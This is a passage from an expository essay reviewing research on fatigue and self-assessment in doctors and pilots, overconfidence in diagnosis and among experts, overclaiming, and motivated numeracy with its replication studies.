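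The randomised result deserves more weight because many of the other studies compared patients before and after a change in the rules, and medicine improves over time for reasons unrelated to doctors' hours. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that ran for more than five years, the apparent benefit in non-surgical specialties disappeared. They rated seven of the eight trials as having a high risk of bias, so even the better evidence is not very good. Residents generally reported better lives outside work with shorter shifts.

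Lark and colleagues likewise found no clear effect on patients. Their review is less independent than most. The body that sets US residents' hours commissioned it to help revise its own rules, the journal did not send it out for its usual peer review, and one of its authors, Karl Bilimoria, led the FIRST trial. Its findings broadly match those of Daitch and colleagues, who had no such connection. Lark and colleagues also point out that nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many errors before anyone is harmed, so a death rate can stay the same even when tired doctors make more mistakes.

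A 2023 pilot scheme in Israel cut shifts in some hospital departments from about 26 hours to between 19 and 21. Daitch and colleagues report that some hospitals later went back to 24-hour shifts because they lacked staff, money or supervisors.

### Surgeons who operate after working at night

If 70% of consultant surgeons were badly mistaken about working while tired, their patients should do worse after the surgeon has been up at night. Anand Govindarajan and colleagues tested this in Ontario in a 2015 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They matched planned daytime operations by doctors who had treated patients between midnight and 7 a.m. the night before with operations of the same kind by the same doctors after nights when they had not.

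In a study of nearly 39,000 patients, 22.2% died, returned to hospital or had a complication within 30 days when their doctor had worked the night before, compared with 22.4% when the doctor had not. The study was large enough that a sizeable average effect on these outcomes is unlikely.

The study doesn't show that the surgeons were unimpaired. The researchers knew from billing records that a doctor had worked during the night, but not how long she had slept. Someone who saw one patient at 1 a.m. may have gone back to bed. Surgeons could also have postponed a difficult operation or let a colleague take over when they felt too tired, and such cases would be missing from the comparison or would count in the surgeon's favour. If so, the good results would partly reflect surgeons' judgement about when not to operate.

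Other studies of surgeons have conflicting results. *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, a 2023 review, contrasts a study by Gawande and colleagues that attributed 33% of errors during operations to excessive fatigue with one by Ellman and colleagues that found no discernible effect on outcomes. The 2025 overview of earlier reviews cites a pooled analysis that found no significant difference in deaths or complications between sleep-deprived surgeons and others.

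So the claim that experienced surgeons "perform effectively" when tired may be true for planned operations, at least if the test is whether patients survive without complications. The danger may be greater in less practised and less supervised work, such as an intern's diagnosis at four in the morning. The Boston trial found the largest difference in interns' diagnoses.

### Flight limits and the pilot's own word

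US airlines carrying passengers don't leave decisions about fatigue to pilots alone. Federal rules known as Part 117, in force since January 2014, set hard limits on how long pilots may work and fly. For a crew of two pilots, the main ones are:

| What the rules limit | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duty period that includes flying | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights |
| Flying time within that period | 8 or 9 hours, depending on start time |
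| Rest beforehand | At least 10 hours, with a chance of 8 hours' uninterrupted sleep |
| Time free of all duty | At least 30 hours in a row in the past 7 days |
| Total flying time | 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 hours in 365 days |

A pilot's duty limit depends on the start time because people are less alert at night. A pilot used to local time who reports for a single flight may be on duty for 14 hours if she starts at 8 a.m., but only 9 if she starts at 1 a.m. All US medical residents have again been allowed to work 24 to 28 hours at a stretch since 2017, when the accrediting body dropped the 16-hour limit for first-year residents.

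These limits work even if a pilot has no idea how impaired she is, because she must stop whether or not she feels tired. However, they only give her the opportunity to sleep. A pilot can spend her rest period in a noisy hotel or up with a sick child and still be within the rules. The captain and the airline can also agree to extend the duty period by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens before take-off. The captain may then have to judge her own fitness when she is most tired and would most like to get home.

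The rules therefore also require every pilot to state before each flight that she is fit for duty. If she reports that she is too tired to fly safely, the airline must not let her fly, even if she is well within the limits on hours. This covers cases that schedulers can't anticipate, but only if she recognises her fatigue and is willing to admit it.

Pilots may find it hard to recognise their own fatigue after several short nights. If they respond like the volunteers in the two-week laboratory experiment, a pilot who has slept six hours a night for a week could sincerely declare herself fit to fly while impaired.

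Pilots readily acknowledge fatigue in general. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a 2021 review, cites a survey in which over 80% of pilots said fatigue affected their flying, and two others in which 67% and 90% said they had at some point made mistakes because of it. Among US Air Force pilots and navigators, 94% reported that fatigue had worsened their performance in some way. In all of these surveys, respondents were describing the past and had little to lose.

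Declaring oneself unfit shortly before a flight is much harder. It can strand passengers and annoy colleagues, and the pilot may worry about her job. The European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, collected surveys of more than 6,000 European pilots carried out between 2010 and 2012. In these surveys, 70% to 80% of tired pilots said they would not file a fatigue report or declare themselves unfit. Fear of punishment or stigma was one reason. The unions were campaigning for stricter limits at the time, and European rules differ from American ones, so the figure may not apply to US airlines. But it suggests many pilots who know they are tired will fly anyway.

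Airlines could make the declaration easier to complete accurately by also asking how many hours the pilot has slept in the past day and week. She probably knows this better than how much her reactions have slowed. A dispatcher could then compare her answer with a fixed threshold, though a pilot who fears losing pay could still give a false figure.

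## Doctors on hard cases: knowledge, confidence and the feeling of expertise

Doctors who are rested and have time to think can also be far too sure of a wrong diagnosis. In a 2013 experiment, American internists (specialists in adult medicine) got nearly every difficult case wrong but felt almost as confident about these cases as about easier ones. The difficult cases were so hard that the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Still, research in other fields suggests that people who know a subject well make fewer mistakes but are at least as sure of their wrong answers as everyone else. Merely feeling like an expert also seems to lead people to claim knowledge they don't have.

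### Four written cases

In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues recruited 118 internists from an online community for doctors. Each doctor read four cases, two easier and two more difficult. The information came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the tests that settled the diagnosis. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they said what help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or something to read.

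| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| More difficult | 5.8% | 6.4 |

The doctors were almost 50 percentage points less accurate on the difficult cases, but their confidence was less than one point lower on a scale that went up to 10. If we read a confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 as 64%, they were overconfident by about 58 percentage points on the difficult cases and 17 on the easier ones. This reading is rough, because a doctor might choose a 6 just to mean that the diagnosis is her best guess.

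More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. That is reasonable when the diagnosis is right, but a doctor who is confidently wrong misses a chance to discover the error. The doctors asked for more reference material on the difficult cases, so they noticed some of the difficulty. However, they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO.

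Meyer and Singh (2016) recall in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* that the doctors tended to keep their diagnoses and stay overconfident even as more test results came in. They argue that overconfident doctors stop asking questions too early and order too few of the tests that could prove them wrong.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

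All the doctors saw the same two difficult cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how internists handle those two cases, but much weaker evidence of how they handle difficult cases in general. Testing more doctors on the same two cases would not solve this problem.

The way researchers choose difficult cases can also make sensible confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, but 90 have a common illness and ten have a rare one. A doctor who diagnoses the common illness every time, with 90% confidence, is right 90 times and perfectly calibrated. If a researcher tests her on only the ten rare cases, she will be wrong every time and still 90% confident. Her self-monitoring is as good as before, but the researcher has picked the patients for whom her experience is misleading.

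This argument doesn't excuse every confident error. In some difficult cases, the findings don't fit the obvious diagnosis, and a careful doctor should notice that. We can't tell from accuracy figures alone how many of the wrong answers came from such cases.

When only 5.8% of diagnoses are right, doctors also have almost no room to be underconfident. On a strict reading of the scale, any average rating above 0.6 out of 10 counts as overconfidence. Moore and Healy's explanation of why people overestimate themselves on hard tasks applies here. A doctor who is usually right will lower her confidence when a case seems odd, but she has no reason to lower it to 6%. Singh himself described the cases to CRICO as "extremely hard".

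Doctors do much better on other sets of written cases. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2015) gave British family doctors a mix of easy, moderate and difficult cases, and those who worked without help were right 63% of the time. If the three levels were equally common, the reported odds imply accuracy of roughly 80% on easy cases, 63% on moderate ones and 44% on difficult ones. In another experiment, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 248 family doctors gave the expected diagnosis 79% of the time.

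The 2013 experiment is therefore good evidence that doctors can be confident about particular cases that they almost always get wrong, though it is a poor guide to how often this happens in an ordinary week. The most important finding is that confidence dropped only slightly from the easier cases to the difficult ones, so a doctor who decides when to get help by how sure she feels would have had little reason to treat them differently.

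### Whether experience helps

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, gathered 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Only 33 analysed how well confidence matched accuracy. Another 24 measured both but did not compare them, and 20 did not report accuracy, mostly because there was no established right answer.

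In their review, Aiyer and colleagues conclude that confidence is rarely aligned with accuracy, regardless of experience. Some of the studies they reviewed found overconfidence, especially on complex cases, while others found underconfidence, including in trainees. They did not assess the quality of the studies, so counting the results on each side would be of little use.

The researchers also used "calibration" to refer to different measures. In 13 studies, they measured the gap between clinicians' confidence and accuracy, which shows whether clinicians are overconfident overall. In 11, they compared clinicians' confidence in right and wrong diagnoses, which measures sensitivity.

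Experienced clinicians seemed better than beginners at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, although they were not always better calibrated. They were also less likely to interpret neutral information as support for the diagnosis they already had in mind. In one study, experienced clinicians were more willing to change their first diagnosis and ask for more information, though that diagnosis was no more accurate than other people's. Experience may therefore help doctors correct a wrong diagnosis even when it doesn't help them avoid one.

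Knowing more medicine did not clearly improve calibration. Among medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with scores on tests of medical knowledge, and a study of resident doctors also found no direct link between calibration and knowledge. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that a clinician's accuracy depends more on her knowledge and the quality of the information she gathers, while her confidence depends more on her years of experience and how much information she has. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient details that had no diagnostic value.

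Years of practice can teach a doctor about her errors only if she hears about them. Suppose she is wrong in ten of every 100 cases, but eight of those patients recover anyway or go to another doctor. She will know of only two errors and could believe she is right 98% of the time. Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who hear nothing may carry on as if they had received good news.

In further analyses of the 2013 data, Meyer and Singh found that doctors at academic hospitals and clinics were better calibrated than other doctors. They suggest that academic doctors learn from teaching and get faster feedback from specialists, but they call this conjecture. Doctors who are better at judging themselves may also be more likely to choose academic jobs. Two studies in the review support the idea that feedback helps, since clinicians who received it during a training period became better calibrated.

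How doctors handle their doubts may also matter. Aiyer and colleagues report that clinicians became more accurate and better calibrated when asked to consider specific alternatives to their diagnosis, but not when asked to reflect without guidance. In the review's only study of group decisions, a panel from several specialties was better calibrated and more confident than a single clinician.

More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, which are easier to score than real patients but less like real work. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Written cases may therefore overstate accuracy, but since confidence fell too, it's hard to say whether clinicians are more or less overconfident in real work.

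### Being sure of a wrong answer

In medicine, knowledge usually grows with years of experience, so their effects are hard to separate. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with nonexperts outside medicine, in climate science, psychological statistics and investment.

Everyone answered questions about the subject and rated how sure they were of each answer. *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* (Dinerstein, 2024), a retired surgeon's commentary for an advocacy group, gives some examples of the questions. In one, people had to say what an investor has left if she buys $1,000 of stock on margin, using $500 of her own money and $500 she borrowed, and the stock falls by half. The answer is nothing, because the remaining $500 of stock only covers the loan.

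The experts were less overconfident on average than the nonexperts and more confident in their right answers. But they were also at least as confident in their wrong answers as the nonexperts were in theirs. These findings may seem to conflict, so here is an invented example in which all of them hold:

| | Right out of 100 | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
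|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert | 60 | 75% | 70% | 73% | 13 points |
| Expert | 80 | 90% | 75% | 87% | 7 points |

The expert is less overconfident overall mainly because she gives fewer wrong answers. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, gives the same explanation for the real experts' lower overconfidence. Someone who always followed this expert's advice would go wrong half as often as someone who always followed the nonexpert's, but would get slightly less warning of a mistake from the expert's tone.

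Some of the experts' advantage also came from finding the questions easier, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Dinerstein reports that when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the advantage disappeared and the experts were more overconfident than the nonexperts. Defining experts by years of experience instead of titles or degrees made no difference.

Experts and nonexperts get different questions wrong, so comparing their confidence when wrong partly compares the questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning a subject makes people blind to their errors. For example, one question was whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (usually the assumption that there is no effect) has a 3% chance of being true. The correct answer is no, because 0.03 is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Many people who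 have taken a statistics course believe the answer is yes and would say so with confidence, while someone who has never heard of a null hypothesis knows that she is guessing.

Han and Dunning also found that both experts and nonexperts had low resolution. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects sensitivity, cannot exceed the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. A nonexpert who gets 60% right can therefore reach at most 0.24, and an expert who gets 80% right at most 0.16. If both scored 0.02, the nonexpert would have reached about 8% of their maximum and the expert 12.5%. Experts with the same resolution as nonexperts could therefore be somewhat better at monitoring themselves, though still poor at it.

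One proposed explanation for experts' misplaced confidence is that exams and careers reward people for right answers more than they punish them for wrong ones. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. Answering pays whenever:

Chance of being right > k ÷ (1 + k)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering is always better than leaving a question blank. With a penalty of one point, it is better only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75%. People who have spent years on tests without penalties have had little practice in noticing when they should leave a question blank. But nonexperts have taken plenty of such tests too, so this lack of practice can explain only part of the difference between the groups.

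Forgetting may also contribute. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), researchers asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations. People with more education judged their ability accurately on generally familiar topics but overrated it on topics related to their college major. The researchers found that people did not realise how much detail they had forgotten. Similarly, a doctor may remember that she once understood how the kidneys regulate salt and wrongly assume she can still explain it.

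### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Felt expertise is a person's belief that she is an expert, as distinct from what she knows. Psychologists can study its effects by asking people about things that don't exist, because any claim to know about them must be wrong. They call such claims overclaiming.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how familiar they were with various terms, some of which the researchers had made up, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more familiarity with the made-up financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology claimed familiarity with made-up biology terms.

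The five studies had 570 participants in total, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The magazine describes those who overclaimed as "more knowledgeable", but the researchers measured how knowledgeable people believed they were. The distinction matters because actual knowledge appears to have the opposite effect.

Some people may have claimed to know the invented terms in order to look clever. To test this, the researchers warned participants that some of the terms were made up. People who felt more expert still overclaimed more, so many of them probably did find the terms familiar.

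The researchers also tried to change how expert people felt. They gave participants either an easy or a difficult geography quiz, then asked whether they knew various places, some of them invented. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to claim they knew places that don't exist, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015). This suggests that felt expertise causes overclaiming. But an easy quiz might also lead people to expect only well-known places on the next list, and so to trust a vague sense of familiarity more. The same researchers later proposed that overclaiming depends on the information around the question, according to a summary from the journal OBHDP (2025).

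In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their own studies to examine the role of actual knowledge. The more people knew about a subject, the less they overclaimed, but the more expert they felt, the more they overclaimed. The researchers also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and manipulated people's expertise in an experiment. Both the comparisons and the experiment supported the conclusion that knowledge protects against overclaiming, though the researchers call the protection "modest".

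Learning a subject usually makes a person feel more expert, which partly cancels out the effect of knowing more. Suppose that an extra year of study directly lowers a person's rate of false claims by four percentage points, but also makes her feel more expert, which raises the rate by three. Her rate falls by only one point overall. A course that made her feel much more expert without teaching her much could raise it.

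People were most likely to overclaim when they felt like experts, and that was also when knowledge protected them most. Someone who feels sure of herself after a weekend course is therefore more likely to overclaim than a specialist who feels equally sure. An employer can't tell the two apart by their confidence alone.

More knowledgeable people were more automatic in judging whether they knew a term, while less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate. Atir and colleagues suggest that deliberating may give people a false sense of familiarity. For example, a person who knows that agencies rate bonds might reason that "pre-rated stocks" must be something similar, and then feel that she has read about them. If so, telling her to think harder could make the problem worse, and she would do better to look the term up.

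Claiming to recognise an invented term in an experiment has no consequences, and it is very different from missing an error in one's work. In a more consequential example (OBHDP, 2024), someone must decide whether to consult a specialist before prescribing a drug. A doctor who wrongly feels that she knows the drug may skip the consultation. But she may also look the drug up out of habit, in which case her false sense of familiarity does no harm.

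### Whether feeling expert closes the mind

People who feel like experts may also be less willing to hear that they are wrong. Ottati, Price and colleagues call this the earned dogmatism effect in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015). They argue that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic, and that people who feel like experts become more dogmatic as a result.

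In some of their six experiments, the researchers used quizzes to make people feel knowledgeable or ignorant. People taking an easy political quiz had to name the current US president, while those taking a difficult one had to name Nixon's first vice-president, according to The Psychologist's *Digest, December 2015* (2015). The researchers also told people that they had done well or badly. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with statements such as "I am open to considering other political viewpoints". Those made to feel expert rated themselves as less open-minded. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes a similar experiment, with 50 people and a general knowledge quiz, that had the same result.

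Other experiments tested what people think experts are entitled to do. In one, 34 people read about Jason, who had lost patience with political opinions he disagreed with. Those told he was an expert in politics found this more acceptable than those told he knew very little about it. In another, people judged whether a party guest would be justified in ignoring the others' political opinions. They were more accepting of this if the guest was the expert, whether the guest was called "John" or "you".

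The six experiments were small, with 272 people in all, or about 45 in each, according to Quartz. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider moderate, an experiment that divides 45 people into two groups would detect it less than 40% of the time, and all six would detect it less than 1% of the time. Even if the effect were large, at 0.8 standard deviations, all six would detect it less than one time in five. The researchers reported support in all six, so either the effect is very large or the published results make it look more reliable than it is.

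Robert Calin-Jageman repeated the experiments and published the results in 2018. The effect appeared again in the experiments that cast people as an expert or a novice, but not in those that relied on success or failure, as the quizzes did. Ottati and colleagues published a reply. Two members of the original team had said in 2015 that if someone found the opposite result, researchers should work out which conditions made the difference.

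The failed replications matter more for self-monitoring than the successful ones. The quizzes were meant to imitate a run of successes, which is one of the main ways people come to feel expert in real life. The party and Jason experiments show only that people believe experts may ignore others' opinions, not that people stop listening once they feel expert. The failures also cast some doubt on the geography experiment on overclaiming, which used easy and difficult quizzes in much the same way but measured something else.

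The quiz experiments would have been hard to interpret even if they had replicated. They compared people who had just succeeded with people who had just failed, so the difference could have come from failure making people more open-minded. Erika Price and Chase Wilson, answering questions online as Open-Minded_Experts (2015) in *Science AMA Series*, accepted that the effect could be described this way. They said they had used a questionnaire because open-minded behaviour is hard to measure in large online studies. The questionnaire relied on people rating their own open-mindedness, and people generally see bias in others more readily than in themselves.

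Experts can also have good reasons to dismiss an objection. Price pointed out that they have often heard the counter-arguments before and are more likely than other people to be right about the facts. A heart surgeon doesn't need to reconsider how blood circulates each time a patient questions it, but she does need to listen when a colleague says a particular patient's readings look wrong, because she can't tell from her general knowledge whether she has misread them.

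If being in the role of expert matters more than feeling like one, hospitals should worry about how others behave around senior doctors as well as about those doctors' confidence. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that junior clinicians are less likely to speak up about possible errors when more experienced ones are present. A senior doctor's mistake can then go uncorrected even if she would have welcomed the correction.

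Price thought that changing the norm within a profession could weaken the effect, though she found it hard to think of a field where expertise doesn't bring status and confidence. Meyer and Singh suggest testing a military exercise in which one group listens to another's reasoning and criticises it. This makes objecting part of someone's job, so a junior doctor can question a diagnosis without seeming to challenge the senior doctor's standing.

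## Whether skill with numbers helps people accept unwelcome evidence

People misread unwelcome figures more often than welcome ones, at least on some topics. Skill with numbers should make unwelcome evidence easier to accept, because it helps people work out what the evidence shows. But in a well-known American experiment, people with better number skills were more divided along political lines on gun control than everyone else. Most later studies have not found this extra division, and in the best of the later studies, skill with numbers helped people as much with unwelcome figures as with welcome ones.

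These experiments are about unwelcome facts, not people's own mistakes. A study of over a thousand psychologists comes closer to addressing such mistakes. After large replications of published findings, the psychologists revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than a Bayesian calculation implied.

### A table that invites the wrong answer

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Each person saw one of four versions. One was about a new cream for skin rashes:

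| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

At first glance the cream works. Of the people who used it, far more got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107). But the group that used the cream was also much bigger. The right comparison is between the shares of each group that got better:

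With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75%

Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84%

People who used the cream were therefore less likely to get better. The researchers chose the numbers so that both usual shortcuts, reading along the top row or down the first column, give the wrong answer.

In the second version they swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer was that the cream worked. The other two versions used the same four numbers, but the rows were cities with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime rose or fell. In one of these versions, the correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, and in the other, that it was more likely to rise.

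Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which here means skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully. Overall, 59% of people got the table wrong. Numeracy made a big difference when the table was about the skin cream, and about 75% of the top tenth in numeracy answered correctly. Only 57% of that group did so when the table was about the gun ban.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table. On the gun ban, liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed an increase. The researchers used a statistical model to compare the accuracy of people who would welcome the correct answer with that of people who would not. The gap was 25 percentage points among those with three right answers on the numeracy test and 45 points among those with seven.

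Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They argue that people who are good with numbers use the skill selectively, when it will help them reach a conclusion that suits their political group. For example, a liberal might see a table in which the ban reduced crime but seems at first glance to have failed. She doesn't want to believe it failed, so she works out the percentages and finds that it worked. If the ban failed but seems at first glance to have worked, she doesn't check. In the model, high numeracy raised accuracy by 21 to 32 points when the right answer was welcome, but by only 3 to 11 points when it was unwelcome.

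The researchers consider this behaviour rational in a narrow sense. One voter's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but she could lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them. The researchers also stress that few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

The evidence for the numeracy part of the claim was never very strong. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as low as 4 points. Only about one person in ten scored seven or more on the numeracy test, which leaves roughly 14 people from each side of politics for each version of the table. The estimate for highly numerate people therefore depends heavily on a model fitted to the whole sample.

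### What later studies found

Researchers use "motivated numeracy" for two findings. One is that people misread a table more often when the right answer is politically unwelcome. The other, which made the experiment famous, is that this bias is larger in people who are good with numbers. For example, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) report in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they found only the first of these. Their mostly British participants read a table about whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalisation. The researchers tested fewer than half of the 1,600 people they had planned to, so they could have missed a moderate difference in bias between more and less numerate people.

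Several other teams have run experiments with the same kind of table. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original experiment on a larger scale. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) covered masks, vaccines and lockdowns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) used guns and skin cream again, and *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) covered five political topics. Some attempts have succeeded. Kahan and Peters, two of the original researchers, repeated their own finding, and Nurse and Grant found the effect in Australians who read about climate change.

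| Study | People | Were numerate people more divided by politics? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Not in general |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 | No political division at all |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | No |

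The study by Stagnaro and colleagues deserves the most weight. The original researchers had suggested that other teams failed because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and who may not reason about politics as ordinary Americans do. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel built to represent the US population, which one of the original researchers confirmed was good enough. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same four numbers as before.

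People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, so the bias is real. But a given increase in numeracy raised accuracy by about 11 points whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite of that in the original experiment. Political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, though this difference could have been due to chance. Only about 470 people saw the gun table, fewer than in the original experiment, so the case against motivated numeracy depends on the combined results from all five topics.

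An earlier study with students, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), also failed to find the effect. It found a general political bias, but not a larger one in highly numerate people. A guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), discussed whether this was a convincing replication. The study's most useful result came from a different part, in which the researchers made students consider competing readings of the figures before answering. The more numerate students were then more likely than the others to choose the reading that was correct but contradicted their beliefs.

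Some people have the skill but don't use it unless something prompts them, and others need the arithmetic done for them. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism. People were more often right when the answer suited their ideology. When they saw the same table again, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. When Yu and Opfer drew the figures as shaded lines of equal length, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, with similar gains for guns and skin cream. Someone presenting an unwelcome result to colleagues should probably calculate the percentages for them.

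In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eleven published effects of numeracy with 209 Polish speakers, and succeeded with six when they used the original measures. The eleven included financial knowledge and understanding of medical risks but not motivated numeracy, so the results do not settle whether skill with numbers helps people accept unwelcome evidence.

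### Reasonable doubt and selective checking

People's politics tend to match what they already believe about the facts, so it is hard to tell whether someone misreads a table out of loyalty to her group or because she trusts her prior beliefs. That trust can be reasonable. For example, a new study that contradicts twenty good ones is probably flawed.

The researchers asked what the table showed, not what was true, so a person's earlier beliefs should not directly change her answer. But they can reasonably affect how carefully she checks it. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime and expects any study to show whatever is true. Suppose also that her first glance at a table is right 80% of the time. The chance that her first glance is right then depends on what she thinks she sees:

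"The ban reduced crime": (0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%

"The ban increased crime": (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

Even if she cares only about accuracy, she has good reason to recheck the second reading and little reason to recheck the first. If she is good with numbers, the recheck will usually succeed, and she will produce the same lopsided results as someone protecting her political identity. In the experiment, the first glance was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. None of this shows that she was entitled to be 90% sure. If she picked up the belief from friends and never looked at the evidence, the same reasoning will help to keep her wrong.

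One unexpected result in the original experiment fits this explanation. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides of politics expected the ban not to work.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of earlier beliefs from that of politics by asking people for their views before showing them the table. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their earlier beliefs, and a further 8 points more likely when it matched their politics. Both seem to matter, although some of the 8 points may come from earlier beliefs that the quick survey missed. Numerate people did not rely on their earlier beliefs any more than others did.

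Yu and Opfer disagree on that last point. In their data, numeracy helped more when the table matched what a person already believed, even for the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics. This isn't good evidence for the prior-belief explanation, though, because the rest of the data is hard to make sense of. On the skin cream, people were right 61% of the time when the table contradicted their beliefs and only 37% when it agreed with them. More than half also leaned towards thinking a new skin cream would make a rash worse. Some of them may have misread the question or clicked carelessly, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

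The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, question what the original result would mean even if it were solid. They use Kahan's own definition of motivated reasoning, which is giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group, and find that nobody in his explanation of the experiment does this. The liberal who dislikes her first impression calculates honestly and gets the right answer, while the one who likes her first impression doesn't calculate at all. The first has a motive to reason that the second lacks, but a motive doesn't distort the reasoning in either case.

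They also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people work out the percentages for the skin cream, where they have nothing at stake, so it is unclear why they would stop when the gun table seems to show a welcome result. Perhaps they fear what they might find. That would be a motive for not reasoning, which is different from reasoning badly. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre don't claim to know what causes the effect, if it exists, but they argue that it would not favour Kahan's theory over its rivals.

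Their argument seems right, but selective checking can do as much damage as distorted reasoning. Suppose an accountant's 100 figures contain 20 errors, ten that make the company look better and ten that make it look worse. If she rechecks only the figures that look bad for the company, even honestly and well, she will remove the second ten errors and leave the first ten. Telling her to be more objective will achieve little, because each of her calculations was already objective. She needs a rule for choosing which figures to recheck before she knows whether she likes them.

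### When psychologists learn that they were probably wrong

Experiments in which people interpret tables of data on political questions are a poor guide to how professionals respond to their own errors. A doctor who accepts that she missed a tumour has to admit a mistake that may damage her reputation, unlike someone who accepts that a gun ban failed. She also has much better reasons to get the facts right than someone filling in an online survey for a dollar. The experiments on felt expertise and closed-mindedness are a poor guide for the same reasons, and they replicated only in part.

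McDiarmid's doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), covers 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. They read summaries of published findings in social psychology and estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. Twelve to 18 months later, they read the results of large replications of the same findings and gave new estimates.

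To work out how far each person should have moved, McDiarmid combined her earlier belief with the replication, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. In one example, a psychologist's best guess is that an effect is 0.25 standard deviations, and she is 85% sure that it is above 0.1, the threshold for "trivial". If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the curve must have a standard deviation of about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error (the margin of uncertainty from sampling) of 0.05. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

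Weight of her earlier belief = 1 ÷ 0.145² ≈ 48

Weight of the replication = 1 ÷ 0.05² = 400

New estimate = (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) ÷ 448 ≈ 0.07

New uncertainty = 1 ÷ √448 ≈ 0.047

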